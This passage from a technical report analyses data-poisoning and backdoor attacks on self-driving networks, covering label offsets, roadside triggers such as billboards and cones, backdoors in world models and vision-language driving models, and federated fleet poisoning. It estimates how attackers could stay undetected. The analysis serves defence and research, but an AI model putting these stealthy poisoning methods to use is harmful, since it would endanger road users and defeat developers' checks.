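The more labels the attacker changes, the less the spread grows. If every label moves by 0.5°, it doesn't grow at all.

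### Training on absolute error

Some developers train on the absolute error, Σ|ŷ − yᵢ|, instead. Every label then pulls on the output equally hard, however far away it is, and the output settles at the median, with as many labels on one side as on the other. If 5% of the labels are far to the right, the median sits slightly right of centre among the unaltered ones, at the point m where

0.95 Φ(m) = 0.5

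Φ(m) is the share of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1° that lies below m. The solution is m ≈ 0.07°, about a seventh of the shift under squared error.

| Change to the labels | Shift, squared error | Shift, absolute error | Standard deviation of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0° | 1.0° |
| 5% by 10° | 0.5° | 0.07° | 2.4° |
| 25% by 2° | 0.5° | 0.38° | 1.3° |
| 100% by 0.5° | 0.5° | 0.5° | 1.0° |

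Absolute error protects well against a few large changes but poorly against many small ones. With absolute error and the correcting network from the bicycle-model example, the car would settle 6 cm off-centre after the 10° attack and 33 cm off-centre after the 2° attack. With squared error, it would settle 44 cm off-centre after either attack.

The scatter of 1° is probably too high. It equals about 15° at the steering wheel, roughly the spread of the whole Udacity dataset, and the angles recorded for similar frames should vary less than that. With a scatter of 0.2°, the median would move by only 0.01° in the 10° attack and 0.09° in the 2° attack.

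Absolute error may be worth using anyway. When Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on unpoisoned data, the one using absolute error completed 52% of its trips in an unfamiliar town, compared with 20% for the one using squared error. However, a median is as insensitive to a minority of correct angles as it is to a minority of false ones. If drivers swerved for a barely visible hazard in only 5% of similar-looking frames, the network would learn almost nothing from those frames.

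Other robust methods also assume that bad labels are rare and far from the correct angle. For example, *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) describes a loss that gives little weight to samples with large errors. The assumption holds if an attacker changes 5% of the labels by 10°, but not if they change 25% by 2°.

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that, for this reason, attackers will often prefer many small changes. They tested the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. It did poorly with linear models on three of four datasets, although the attacks were built to pass such filters and altered the inputs as well as the labels.

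### What the arithmetic assumes

As with triggers, the formula pΔ holds only if the network can't tell altered frames from the rest. If all the altered frames come from one drive at dusk, the network may learn to steer 10° off at dusk but correctly by day.

The network must also average over similar frames rather than memorise each one. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), experiments with randomly corrupted labels showed that deep networks can memorise, fitting wrong labels as well as right ones. A network that had memorised its frames might steer correctly on most new images and jump by several degrees on a few, which is less dangerous than a steady bias because the jumps don't last. However, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, point out that single frames don't show speed, so a network given frames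 from both fast and slow drives has to predict average behaviour.

Finally, p is the share of false labels after the developer has selected and balanced the frames, and balancing can raise it greatly. Codevilla and colleagues sorted frames into eight bins by steering angle and drew equally from each, so that rare sharp turns counted for more. Suppose 80% of a dataset is straight road, all in one bin, and a bin for sharp right turns holds 1%. An attacker adds 10° to the labels of one straight-road frame in twenty, which moves those frames into the sharp-turn bin. They now make up four fifths of that bin, and the sampler draws them almost as often as all the remaining straight-road frames together. Their share of the straight-road images in training rises from 5% to 44%, and the network's output on a straight road moves by 4.4° instead of 0.5°. A 2° change might leave the frames in their original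 bin, where balancing would not raise their share.

### Five forms of label change

The effect of false labels on driving depends on their pattern as well as their size. The table uses the example car and the correcting network again. The last column estimates the rise in MSE on a clean test set, in squared radians at the steering wheel. These estimates assume that the extra error is unrelated to the errors the network already makes. For comparison, Chernikova and colleagues' regression model had an MSE of 0.03.

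| Change to the labels | What the car does | Rise in test MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 1°, averaged over 100 similar frames | wavers by about 0.1° of steering | 0.0007 |
| Every label 0.1° too far right | drives 9 cm off-centre | 0.0007 |
| Every label 0.5° too far right | drives 44 cm off-centre | 0.017 |
| 5% of labels reversed | runs 17 cm wide in a bend of 80 m radius | 0.0007 |
| 25% of labels reversed | runs 87 cm wide there, just over the line | 0.018 |
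| All labels reversed | turns the wrong way | 0.29 |
| Labels 100 ms early or late | turns in too late or too early | under 0.003 |
| Sharp bends only (3% of frames), 1° too little steering | runs 87 cm wide in those bends | 0.002 |

A rise of 0.017 would be obvious to a developer who compares the network with an earlier version on the same test recordings. Without that comparison, the rise is easy to miss, because the ordinary design variants that Du and colleagues tried differed by about 0.02.

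**Random noise** does the least harm, because errors to the left and right cancel in the average. Codevilla and colleagues expect that steering errors unrelated from one moment to the next will cause slight oscillation at most. Near full lock, however, the errors don't fully cancel if the noisy labels are clipped to the permitted range, because a label at the limit can then move only inwards. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) simulates poisoned actions with this kind of clipped noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces a label of 1 to 0.8 on average, so the network would steer too little in the tightest turns.

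**A constant offset** produces the steady bias already described. Tampuu and colleagues note that the usual losses barely penalise weak, consistent errors, although these can make a car drift off its path. The average signed error, in which left and right errors have opposite signs, would reveal an offset much more clearly than the MSE. Adding mirrored copies of the frames can weaken the attack, because an offset of 0.5° to the right becomes 0.5° to the left in the copy. The two offsets cancel wherever the network can't tell a mirrored road from a real one, but it often can, because mirroring puts oncoming traffic on the wrong side.

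**Left-right reversal** changes a label y to −y. If a share p of the labels is reversed, the average becomes

ŷ = (1 − 2p) y

Reversing the sign of 5% of the recorded steering angles makes the network steer 10% too little in bends. At 25%, it steers half as much as it should, and at 50% it doesn't steer at all. On a straight road, the correct angle is near zero, so reversing its sign has little effect. A developer can cause the same problem by mirroring images and forgetting to reverse their steering angles.

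**A delay** between image and angle is the only one of these changes for which there are driving results, and they come from engineers who wanted to improve a car. Tampuu and colleagues trained steering networks for a 1:10 scale car on a 17-metre indoor track. A human had driven the training laps in an average of 8.33 seconds, recorded at 20 frames per second. By moving the rows of the label file up or down, the team paired each image with a command given up to 100 ms before it or 200 ms after it. They then raised the car's speed until it kept crashing, backed off slightly and timed about 25 laps. These are the results with the network's normal computing time of 24 ms:

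| Command paired with each image | Average lap at the highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 100 ms before the image | 10.3 s |
| 50 ms before | 9.3 s |
| same moment | 8.5 s |
| 50 ms after | 7.4 s |
| 100 ms after | no collision-free lap at any speed |

Pairing each image with a steering command recorded earlier makes the car turn late, and driving more slowly compensates. Pairing it with a later command makes the car turn early. Using commands from 50 ms after the image helped because it made up for delays in the car, but using commands from 100 ms after made the car undrivable. Slowing down didn't help, probably because the network had learned to give, at each point, the command the driver gave about 20 cm further on. The computing delay offsets part of that distance, but less of it at low speed. When the team added 25 ms of computing time, the same network lapped safely in 8.0 seconds.

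These figures won't transfer directly to a full-size car. The track was 70 to 80 cm wide with tight turns, and the driver used a gamepad, mostly steering fully left, fully right or straight ahead. If a car travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway turns 100 ms early into a bend of 320 m radius, it points less than half a degree too far inwards, which a network that corrects its heading should be able to correct.

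The same team found that average error can hide bad timing. A network trained on laps of about 15 seconds hit the walls twice in ten laps at that speed. At about 24 seconds per lap, it hit them 16 times, mostly because it turned too early, yet its average error on recordings of the slower driving was only 12% higher. Someone who chooses the training recordings could therefore cause a timing fault by supplying drives at the wrong speed, without editing a label.

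**Changes confined to sharp bends** need few labels. If such bends make up 3% of the 33,608 frames, adding 4° to a quarter of their labels alters 252 frames, or 0.75% of the dataset, and shifts the steering there by 1°. The test score hardly changes because bends are rare. Codevilla and colleagues show that an average can hide poor performance in turns. Two unpoisoned networks that chose between four driving actions on real recordings had average accuracies of 78% and 83% but scored 32% and 51% in turns. Reporting the error separately for bends would reveal the attack, provided the labels on the test bends are correct.

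### When the test labels are false too

Developers often split one set of recordings into training and test frames. Tampuu and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 80% of their frames to training and 20% to validation, and stopped training when the validation error no longer improved. They also kept a separate test set. If an attacker alters the recordings before a random split, both parts contain about the same share of false labels.

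A network trained on the poisoned labels then scores better than one trained on clean labels. The table shows the mean squared error in squared degrees at the road wheels, again with a scatter of 1°.

| Change to the labels | Clean test: clean network | Clean test: poisoned network | Poisoned test: clean network | Poisoned test: poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by 10° | 1.00 | 1.25 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
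| 25% by 2° | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 100% by 0.5° | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The poisoned test set reverses the networks' ranking in each case, so a developer who picks the network with the lowest error picks the worse one. A test set with 5% of its labels off by 10° might look suspicious, since even the better network scores badly on it. A constant offset lacks this warning sign, because the poisoned network gets exactly the same score as a clean network would on clean data.

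Even with correct labels, the variant with the lowest mean squared error drove best in only 6 of 12 comparisons between variants of Codevilla and colleagues' networks. A closed-loop test avoids the problem of false labels because it doesn't compare the network's steering with recorded angles.

### What experiments have measured

There appears to be no published study in which researchers altered a known share of the steering labels in a centrally held dataset, trained a network on that dataset and reported how much its steering changed. There also seems to be no such study of other networks that predict a continuous number from images. Researchers have tested label attacks on steering in federated learning, but there the attacker controls vehicles that take part in the training.

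Several studies come close to testing an attack that changes recorded steering angles. Sosnin and colleagues, like the earlier *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), retrained part of PilotNet on Udacity video and calculated the most damage that false labels could do, but did not carry out an attack. Software testers also plant faults such as wrong labels, but they do so to check whether a test set detects them, not to measure the effect on driving. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) studied such faults in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, and *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) notes that their study included a network that predicts steering angles.

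In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (November 2025), Kalra, Datta and colleagues still described their work as the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. They used a simulated racing car that chose between five actions, and they altered images while leaving every label correct.

Most label attacks whose effects have been measured target classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels on handwritten digits lowered a simple linear classifier's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and flipping 20% lowered it by 7. On pictures of clothing, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.7 points. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the share of false labels, and a formula that treats the network as a plain average can't account for that.

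*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) supports the worry about rare scenes. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the labels, made a vehicle classifier mistake 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so if the 0.5% refers to the whole training set, the attacker changed about one truck label in six. This is far from a majority, so the rule that a model predicts the most common label is only a rough guide. The unchanged accuracy is probably partly luck, because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should lower it by about 2.9 points. The paper reports that a drop of this size is within the normal variation between training runs.

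It also argues that an attack on one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. Steering error has no such limit, because squared error grows with the size of the mistake. A 4° error in the sharp bends would add about 0.03 to the test MSE, doubling Chernikova and colleagues' figure, whereas a 1° error would add 0.002. An attacker who wants to avoid detection in a test on clean data must therefore keep the errors small as well as rare.

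False labels can plant a backdoor as well as shift an average. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines one such attack, FLIP, which targets an image classifier and changes only the labels, leaving every training image unchanged.

The missing steering experiment would be cheap to run because the Udacity recordings are free. It would need to compare a few large label changes with many small ones under both losses, and then test the trained networks in a driving simulator.

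## Hidden triggers in camera images

False labels spread over ordinary frames conflict with the correct labels in the rest of the training data. An attacker can avoid this conflict by attaching the false labels to a pattern that no correctly labeled frame contains, such as an unusual roadside sign. The network can then learn a separate response to the sign and steer normally when the sign is absent.

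### Why a rare pattern needs so few frames

Suppose the network learns to add an angle b to its ordinary output ŷ whenever the trigger is in view. Training on squared error looks for the b with the smallest total error over the n frames that contain the trigger:

minimise Σ (ŷᵢ + b − yᵢ)², so b = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

The added angle is the average difference between the labels on frames with the trigger and the angles the network would otherwise output for them. Frames without the trigger don't affect it, as in the dilution formula for rare triggers.

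Suppose 100 frames of straight road all show the sign and are labeled 4° to the right at the road wheels. The correct angle is zero, so b is 4°.

Now suppose that 300 honest frames show a lookalike sign, and the drivers in them went straight ahead. If the network can't tell the two signs apart, the average becomes

b = (100 × 4° + 300 × 0°) / 400 = 1°

which is a quarter of the intended angle. That is not necessarily harmless. An added 1° is just enough to carry the example car over the lane line, even when the network keeps correcting its course. With 700 honest frames, b falls to 0.5° and the car stays in its lane, 44 cm off-centre.

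Training on absolute error changes this result because the median of 300 zeros and 100 false labels is zero. The backdoor fails until the poisoned frames outnumber the lookalikes. But absolute error gives no protection against a unique pattern, because without lookalikes the median is also the attacker's label.

The attacker's labels also have to be consistent. *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of robots that follow camera images and written instructions, reports that random target movements worked poorly and did serious damage to normal behaviour. Reversing every movement worked better, probably because random errors average out.

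All this assumes that the network learns to recognise the trigger, which would reduce its training error only slightly. With a 15:1 steering ratio, ignoring the sign in 100 such frames among Udacity's centre-camera images would add only about 0.003 to the mean squared error on the training data. The network could also remove that error by memorising the individual frames, and the sign would then have no effect in a new place. Varied backgrounds make the frames harder to memorise and the sign more useful as a cue.

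The experiment by Costales and colleagues, who overwrote weights in a finished steering network, gives little evidence of how few poisoned frames an attack needs. They added poisoned copies of half their Udacity images, making a third of the retraining set poisoned, because a smaller share had worked much less well in early trials. But they could change only a small selection of weights, and a network that learns from poisoned data throughout its training has far more freedom to adapt.

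An attacker with a copy of the network can poison fewer frames by designing a more effective trigger. The robot attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* keeps the network fixed and adjusts the surface pattern, position and size of a three-dimensional object to strengthen the object's influence on the robot's movements. An attacker who only supplies recordings would have to design the trigger on a substitute network.

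### What mirroring does to a trigger

Many developers add a mirrored copy of each training image, with the steering angle reversed. If the poisoned frames show a sign on the left verge and are labelled 4° to the right, their copies show the sign on the right verge and are labelled 4° to the left. The effect on the attack depends on whether the network can distinguish the copies from the originals.

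| Trigger | Can the network tell the copies apart? | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disc, side ignored | no | the labels average to 0°, so there is no backdoor |
| Plain disc, side recognised | yes, by position | to steer right for a disc on the left, and left for one on the right |
| Sign with lettering | yes, by the lettering | to steer right at the real sign |
| Any trigger meant to cause braking | irrelevant | to brake, from twice as many examples |

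If the developer mirrors only a share q of the frames and discards their originals, the first case gives (1 − 2q) × 4°, which is 1.6° when q is 30%.

Mirroring is probably a weak defence against a roadside sign used as a trigger. A convolution responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, but the fully connected layers that follow weigh each position separately, so the network can distinguish a sign on the left from one on the right. A steering network needs this ability because lane markings on the left and right call for different steering. Mirroring is more likely to cancel a trigger that is symmetrical left to right and appears in the middle of the image.

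If the recorded steering angle is false, the label for each side-camera or artificially shifted image is that false angle plus a genuine correction back towards the lane. The training data therefore includes examples of correcting course with the trigger in view, so the backdoor is more likely to add an angle to the network's usual output than to hold the output at a fixed value. An added 4° would still push the example car 3.5 m sideways, a full lane.

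These predictions come from the averaging formula, and only a training run could confirm them. They don't apply to an attacker who can change the dataset after augmentation, because that attacker can choose the final label of every copy.

### A billboard beside a simulated track

The best-known backdoor in a network that turns camera images into steering angles comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which Liu, Ma and colleagues published at the 2018 NDSS security conference. They attacked a network that steers a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The trigger was a special image on roadside billboards that they placed at several points around the track.

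Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a trained network, retrains it and publishes the altered version for others to use, rather than adding poisoned recordings to someone else's dataset. The attacker has the full network but none of its original training data.

Their general method has three stages. They first pick an internal unit of the network that the image can strongly influence, and compute a pattern that makes this unit respond as strongly as possible. They then construct artificial inputs to replace the missing training data. Finally, they retrain the later layers on these inputs, with and without the pattern, so that the pattern produces the chosen output and other inputs produce the usual one. The paper explains the method mainly with a face recogniser and gives little detail on adapting it to a steering angle. For the driving network, the three stages took 1 minute,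 100 minutes and 2 minutes on a laptop.

The retraining trained the network to steer slightly right when the billboard came into view. Without the billboard, the retrained network had a test error of 0.018, the same as the original network's. With it, the error was 0.393, about 22 times as high. In the simulator, the car turned right at the billboards and eventually left the track.

The size of the steering error is unclear. The simulator measures steering from −1 to 1, and Liu and colleagues describe the test error as a sum of squared errors. If 0.393 is actually the average squared error, the typical error is its square root, about 0.63, or nearly two thirds of full lock, which is hard to call a slight turn. If 0.393 is a sum over several frames, the typical error was smaller, but they don't report the number of frames.

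Liu and colleagues demonstrate the attack in closed-loop driving with pictures from a normal run and a triggered run, but they do not report how many runs they made, how fast the car was going or how many billboards it passed before leaving the track. The demonstration does show that a steering network can drive normally and still steer the car off the track in response to a roadside object.

It is less clear whether someone who only supplies data could do the same. Liu and colleagues computed their pattern from the finished network, and found that retraining with an arbitrary logo hardly worked. But they were trying to change an existing face recogniser without its original data. When the logo is in the original training data, there is no earlier training to override, and in the next experiment a plain red square gave nearly full control.

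### Correct labels and a red square

Kalra and colleagues attacked a simulated car without changing any labels. They used Car Racing, a game that shows the car and track from above in images of 96 × 96 pixels. The car can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. They took frames in which the recorded driver, a trained program, had accelerated, and put a red 3 × 3 pixel square in the top left corner of each.

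They marked 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. Over ten training runs, the square made the network accelerate in 96% of test images, compared with 31% for a network trained on clean data. Without the square, the average game score was 839, compared with 841 for the clean network, so a developer who looked only at the score would not have noticed the attack.

Less conspicuous triggers worked less well. A square of fixed random noise reached 80% at the same poisoning level and came close to full control only when 20–25% of the acceleration frames were poisoned. Making the square larger than about 5 × 5 pixels did not improve the results.

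The game score stayed roughly stable until the attackers marked 70–80% of the acceleration frames with a red square, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suspect unstable training. A simpler explanation is that at 100%, every training example of acceleration included the square, so the network did not learn to accelerate in normal play, where the square is absent.

The timing of the trigger strongly affects the damage. The attackers limited themselves to 100 triggered steps. Placing these at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but placing them when the network was almost certain of a different action lowered it to −4,732. The standard error of 1,179 over 100 runs implies a standard deviation more than twice the size of the average, so a few disastrous runs probably account for much of the fall. Choosing the moments required access to the network's outputs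 while it drove. A roadside attacker could approximate this timing by putting a sign just before a sharp bend.

The danger of correct labels for steering may be smaller than this experiment suggests. The gap in the formula for b is the difference between the label and what the network would output without the trigger. Suppose a sign stands beside right-hand bends correctly labeled 4°. If the network already outputs 3.5° from the lane markings, the sign can contribute only 0.5°, and it contributes nothing once the network outputs the full 4° without it.

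Training a network to choose between actions usually rewards it for giving the correct action a probability of 99.9% rather than 99%, so an extra clue remains useful even after the network chooses correctly. Training a steering network with squared error offers no such reward once the angle is correct, so clean-label poisoning should work best in scenes where the correct angle is hard to predict, such as bends in rain or darkness. The experiment's training method was close to those this report covers, but its network controlled the accelerator rather than the steering angle, and its trigger was digital and in a fixed position.

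### Two cones that bend the lane

The strongest evidence for triggers made of real objects concerns lane detection. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one fallen over, placed close together near the edge of the neighbouring lane. Single cones are common on roads, but the team searched common traffic datasets and did not find this arrangement.

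They started from 3,626 training images in the public TuSimple dataset, inserted the cones into a few of them and redrew the lane boundaries in the wrong direction. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs and measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one implied by the detected lane. The table gives the average angle over 50 test images with the cones.

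| Poisoned images | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| 20 (0.55%) | 22.3° | 24.6° | 15.8° | 23.4° |
| 100 (2.8%) | 24.6° | 25.4° | 20.8° | 24.6° |

On images without the cones, the poisoned detectors were within 0.1° of the clean ones. Twenty poisoned images had nearly as much effect as a hundred. The formula predicts this for a pattern that clean data doesn't contain, because once the detector recognises the cones, further examples barely change the average.

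In a second attack, the raw images looked correct to a human checker. Developers shrink large images before training, and the shrinking method combines only some of the original pixels. Someone who knows the method can slightly change those pixels so that the image looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different scene when shrunk. In this attack, a right-hand bend with correct lane markings became a left-hand bend with two cones, while the annotation still described a right-hand bend. Detectors trained on these images were off by 21° to 35° on average when the cones appeared.

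Han and colleagues call this a clean-annotation attack, but the annotations are correct only until the computer shrinks the images. The gap between label and image is then as large as in an ordinary label attack, so the limit on clean-label steering attacks doesn't apply. The attacker must know how the developer shrinks images, but most of the 21 open-source lane detectors the team examined used one of two common methods. Steering datasets go through a similar shrinking step. A developer checking for tampering should therefore look at the shrunken images that enter the network.

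The team also tried the attack on two real vehicles, an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo test car. The cones caused detection errors at several distances. In one test, the ground vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The paper shows these tests in pictures but does not report how many succeeded or failed.

A lane detector outputs lane boundaries, and other software decides how to steer between them. It is therefore more like the later PilotNet, which output a path, than like a network that outputs a steering angle. A path network trained on lane edges marked by people could be vulnerable in nearly the same way as a lane detector, because the people who mark the edges supply its labels.

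### Other cars as the trigger

A trigger can also be an event on the road. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used manoeuvres by two nearby cars as triggers, such as overtaking the victim car on both sides at once. They argue that printed patterns are unreliable because their appearance changes with viewpoint, distance and light.

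The attack targeted driving programs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. These programs learned from recorded drives by offline reinforcement learning, which uses both the recorded actions and a score for each one. The attackers altered 10% of the data so that a program would suddenly turn left or brake after the trigger manoeuvre, and changed the scores to match. With the simplest manoeuvre, the most vulnerable kind of program failed to reach its destination on every triggered trip, whether the route was easy, medium or hard. With a more complicated manoeuvre, in which one car braked while the other overtook, failure rates ranged from 90% on easy routes to 56% on hard ones.

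The team also tested behaviour cloning, with much weaker results.

| Routes | Clean program, failed trips | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| Medium | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| Hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |

On the hard routes, the trigger made no visible difference. The behaviour-cloning program drove poorly even without an attack, and a program that barely manages its task may also be slow to learn a complicated exception. This is a reason not to apply the headline figure of 100% to networks that copy human drivers.

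Manoeuvres similar to the trigger also set off the attack by mistake. For example, a program trained to react to two overtaking cars also reacted to one. Without further precautions, such lookalikes caused failures in 78% to 100% of trips. Adding recordings of lookalikes with correct actions cut the failures to between 0% and 13%. The team used as many of these recordings as poisoned ones, so the attacker actually contributed about twice the stated 10% of the dataset.

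Correctly labeled frames that resemble the trigger can therefore either weaken a backdoor or make it more precise. If the network can't distinguish them from the trigger, they weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, as the 300 frames did. Otherwise, the network learns to respond more narrowly to the trigger itself.

None of these programs used a camera; the simulator gave them numbers describing their speed, direction and surroundings. A steering network that receives one image at a time could recognise the positions of the cars in that image, but not overtaking. Two cars ahead in the neighbouring lanes are common on a motorway, so correctly labelled images of that arrangement would probably outnumber the poisoned ones and keep the network from learning the trigger. The threat is greater for networks that process video, because they can detect how the cars move.

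An attacker would also need to produce the trigger manoeuvre in real traffic. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated the traffic situations from which other vehicles could produce the trigger while still driving normally. In the scenarios they tested, they activated an existing backdoor nearly 100% of the time.

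### Planners and models that read the scene

Newer driving systems give attackers targets other than the steering label. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. In one triggered scene shown in the paper, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow disappears from the poisoned model's prediction, leaving a clear road. The planning module, which was not altered, then continues towards the rider, whereas it swerves when used with a clean world model.

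The attackers did not change the recorded driving actions, so a check of steering angles or paths would find nothing wrong. Developers who train a planner on top of a world model have to check both the images and the recorded actions for tampering.

Some research systems also use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that makes such a model recommend sudden acceleration when a red balloon is in view. The backdoor worked in 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding balloons. In street images with digitally inserted objects, the success rate ranged from 57% to 90% across five kinds of object, two models and two dangerous actions. The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes.

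Ni and colleagues assumed that the attacker supplies the finished model. They trained it on 3,000 poisoned images together with the 3,000 originals and their normal answers, so half the training images were poisoned. When they left out the originals, the model gave the dangerous answer for 96% to 100% of ordinary images. With the originals included, the rate was between 0% and 3.7%.

Even a low rate could expose the backdoor. If a car asked the model for one decision per second, a rate of 0.3% would produce an unprompted "accelerate suddenly" about every five and a half minutes. Ordinary test drives would soon reveal this, unless the software that carries out the decisions ignored isolated ones. The team tested single images and text answers, not driving, so the experiment does not show how a car would respond or how long the backdoor would stay hidden.

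*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as triggers. These are hard to spot in a dataset because reflections look natural in a street scene. But windscreens and wet roads produce reflections all the time, so the attacker would need a distinctive one. Otherwise, clean frames with similar reflections would weaken the trigger.

### Would the trigger work at the roadside?

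Digital triggers are easy for a network to recognise. In the experiments by Costales and Kalra, the pattern kept the same size, brightness and position in every image. As a car approaches a real sign, by contrast, the sign grows from a few pixels near the horizon, moves towards the edge of the image and disappears.

*Detector Collapse* (2024) measured this problem with a backdoor in an object detector. The researchers recorded 100 consecutive frames in each of several regions, with the trigger 1 to 5 m from the camera and at angles from 15° to 165°. A fixed printed pattern became much less effective as the angle and distance changed. A backdoor trained on the general features of a basketball and triggered by a real ball was more robust. Even 5 m is very close by road standards, because a car at 25 m/s covers it in a fifth of a second.

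A sign's size can be used to estimate how long it stays useful as a trigger. The estimates here are for a camera that covers 60° from left to right in 128 pixels and a sign 5 m to the side of the car's path. The trigger is assumed to work once the sign is 5 pixels wide, the size beyond which Kalra and colleagues saw no further gain. The last column shows the smallest fixed error at the road wheels that would take the example car to the edge of its lane before the sign leaves the image.

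| Width of sign | Usable stretch of road | Time at 10 m/s | Time at 25 m/s | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 14 m | 1.4 s | 0.5 s | 1.5° |
| 2 m | 36 m | 3.6 s | 1.4 s | 0.2° |
| 3 m | 58 m | 5.8 s | 2.3 s | 0.1° |

A billboard is therefore a much more plausible trigger than a sticker. At 25 m/s, the steering error needed with the 1 m sign would exceed the limits of the bicycle model, so a sign that small is mainly a threat to slower cars. The attack may be harder than estimated, because a network may need far more than 5 pixels to recognise a sign that changes size and position. The estimates also assume that the backdoor fixes the steering angle. If the backdoor only adds an error to the normal output, that error must exceed about 1° whatever the size of the sign.

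If an attacker places a real object beside the road while the fleet is recording, the fleet's cameras capture training images of it from many distances. This may explain why the billboards in *Bait and Switch* worked almost as well after the researchers moved them a few metres. An attacker who edits image files has to reproduce the changes in the object's size and angle as the car approaches. Zhou and colleagues had to account for the same changes in their evasion attack, so they designed each billboard for a sequence of approaching views.

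Light is harder to plan for, and the driving studies measure its effect poorly. Liu and colleagues varied the trigger's transparency in their face recogniser, which is a rough substitute for a faded or badly lit sign. On one set of faces, the attack's success rate fell from 99% with a solid trigger to 36% with a 70% transparent one. On another set, it fell only to 91%. Glare, darkness and rain would also change the rest of the image, so these figures can't be used to predict how a sign would perform at night.

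The risk of accidental activation limits the attacker's choice of object. A common object gives many opportunities to cause a crash, but recordings that the attacker hasn't altered weaken its effect, and a test driver may meet it by chance. A unique object avoids both problems, but someone has to bring it to the road, perhaps where other people can see it. The two cones are a compromise because they are ordinary objects in an arrangement that is rare but easy to set up. Since triggers can be activated by accident, a developer can search for them by recording test drives past many unusual signs and objects and looking for places where the steering changes although the road does not.

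## Poisoning a fleet that trains one model together

In federated learning, cars keep their recordings and send only model updates to a server. An attacker who owns or hacks one participating car can therefore influence the network that every car in the fleet receives, without getting false data into the developer's storage.

### One round of training

Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues (2024), in *SecFedDrive*, describe the procedure for a network that predicts steering angles. Each round has four steps:

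1. The server sends the current weights to the cars.
2. Each car trains the network on its own images and steering angles, which changes the weights.
3. Each car sends its new weights to the server and keeps its recordings.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

The average usually gives more influence to cars with more data. If car k has nₖ frames and returns the weights wₖ, the new shared weights are

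w_new = Σ nₖ wₖ / Σ nₖ

Suppose three cars with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 frames return 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 for one weight. The new value is (200 + 240 + 600) / 4,000 = 0.26. In a large fleet, the server often picks only some of the cars for each round.

Researchers have trained steering networks this way since at least *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning* (2021), and it seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. The survey *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) cites a comparison in which federated and central training gave similar results at several noise levels. In *Lightweight Temporal Transformer Decomposition for Federated Autonomous Driving*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a network that uses recent frames and steering angles as well as the current image. On Udacity recordings, its RMSE was 0.107 with a server averaging the updates and 0.088 with central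 training. On CARLA simulator recordings, the federated version did better, with an RMSE of 0.072 against 0.091.

### What a car's owner controls

Anyone who owns or hacks a car in a federation may control the car's images, labels and training software. The owner can also change the weights just before the car sends them.

The server can't check the recordings because it never receives them. It may not see each car's weights either, because some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result. *Dual Defense*, which proposes a way to protect both privacy and security, notes that this makes anomalies harder to detect because most detection methods need unencrypted updates.

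The frame count is another weak point if the server weights each car's update by whatever number the car reports. If nine honest cars report 1,000 frames each and a tenth falsely claims 9,000, the tenth car's update gets half the weight in the average. Capping the count or weighting every car equally would prevent this.

### Poisoned data and forged updates

An attacker who poisons data alters the recordings and lets the normal training software run. The effect is roughly the label averaging described earlier, diluted by the other cars. If one of ten cars that contribute equally shifts all its labels 5° to the right, the shared network should steer about 0.5° too far right. This is an estimate, because averaging weights is not the same as averaging steering angles. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, the same calculation gives 0.0005°, so an attacker would need to compromise many cars, perhaps through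 a security flaw they share.

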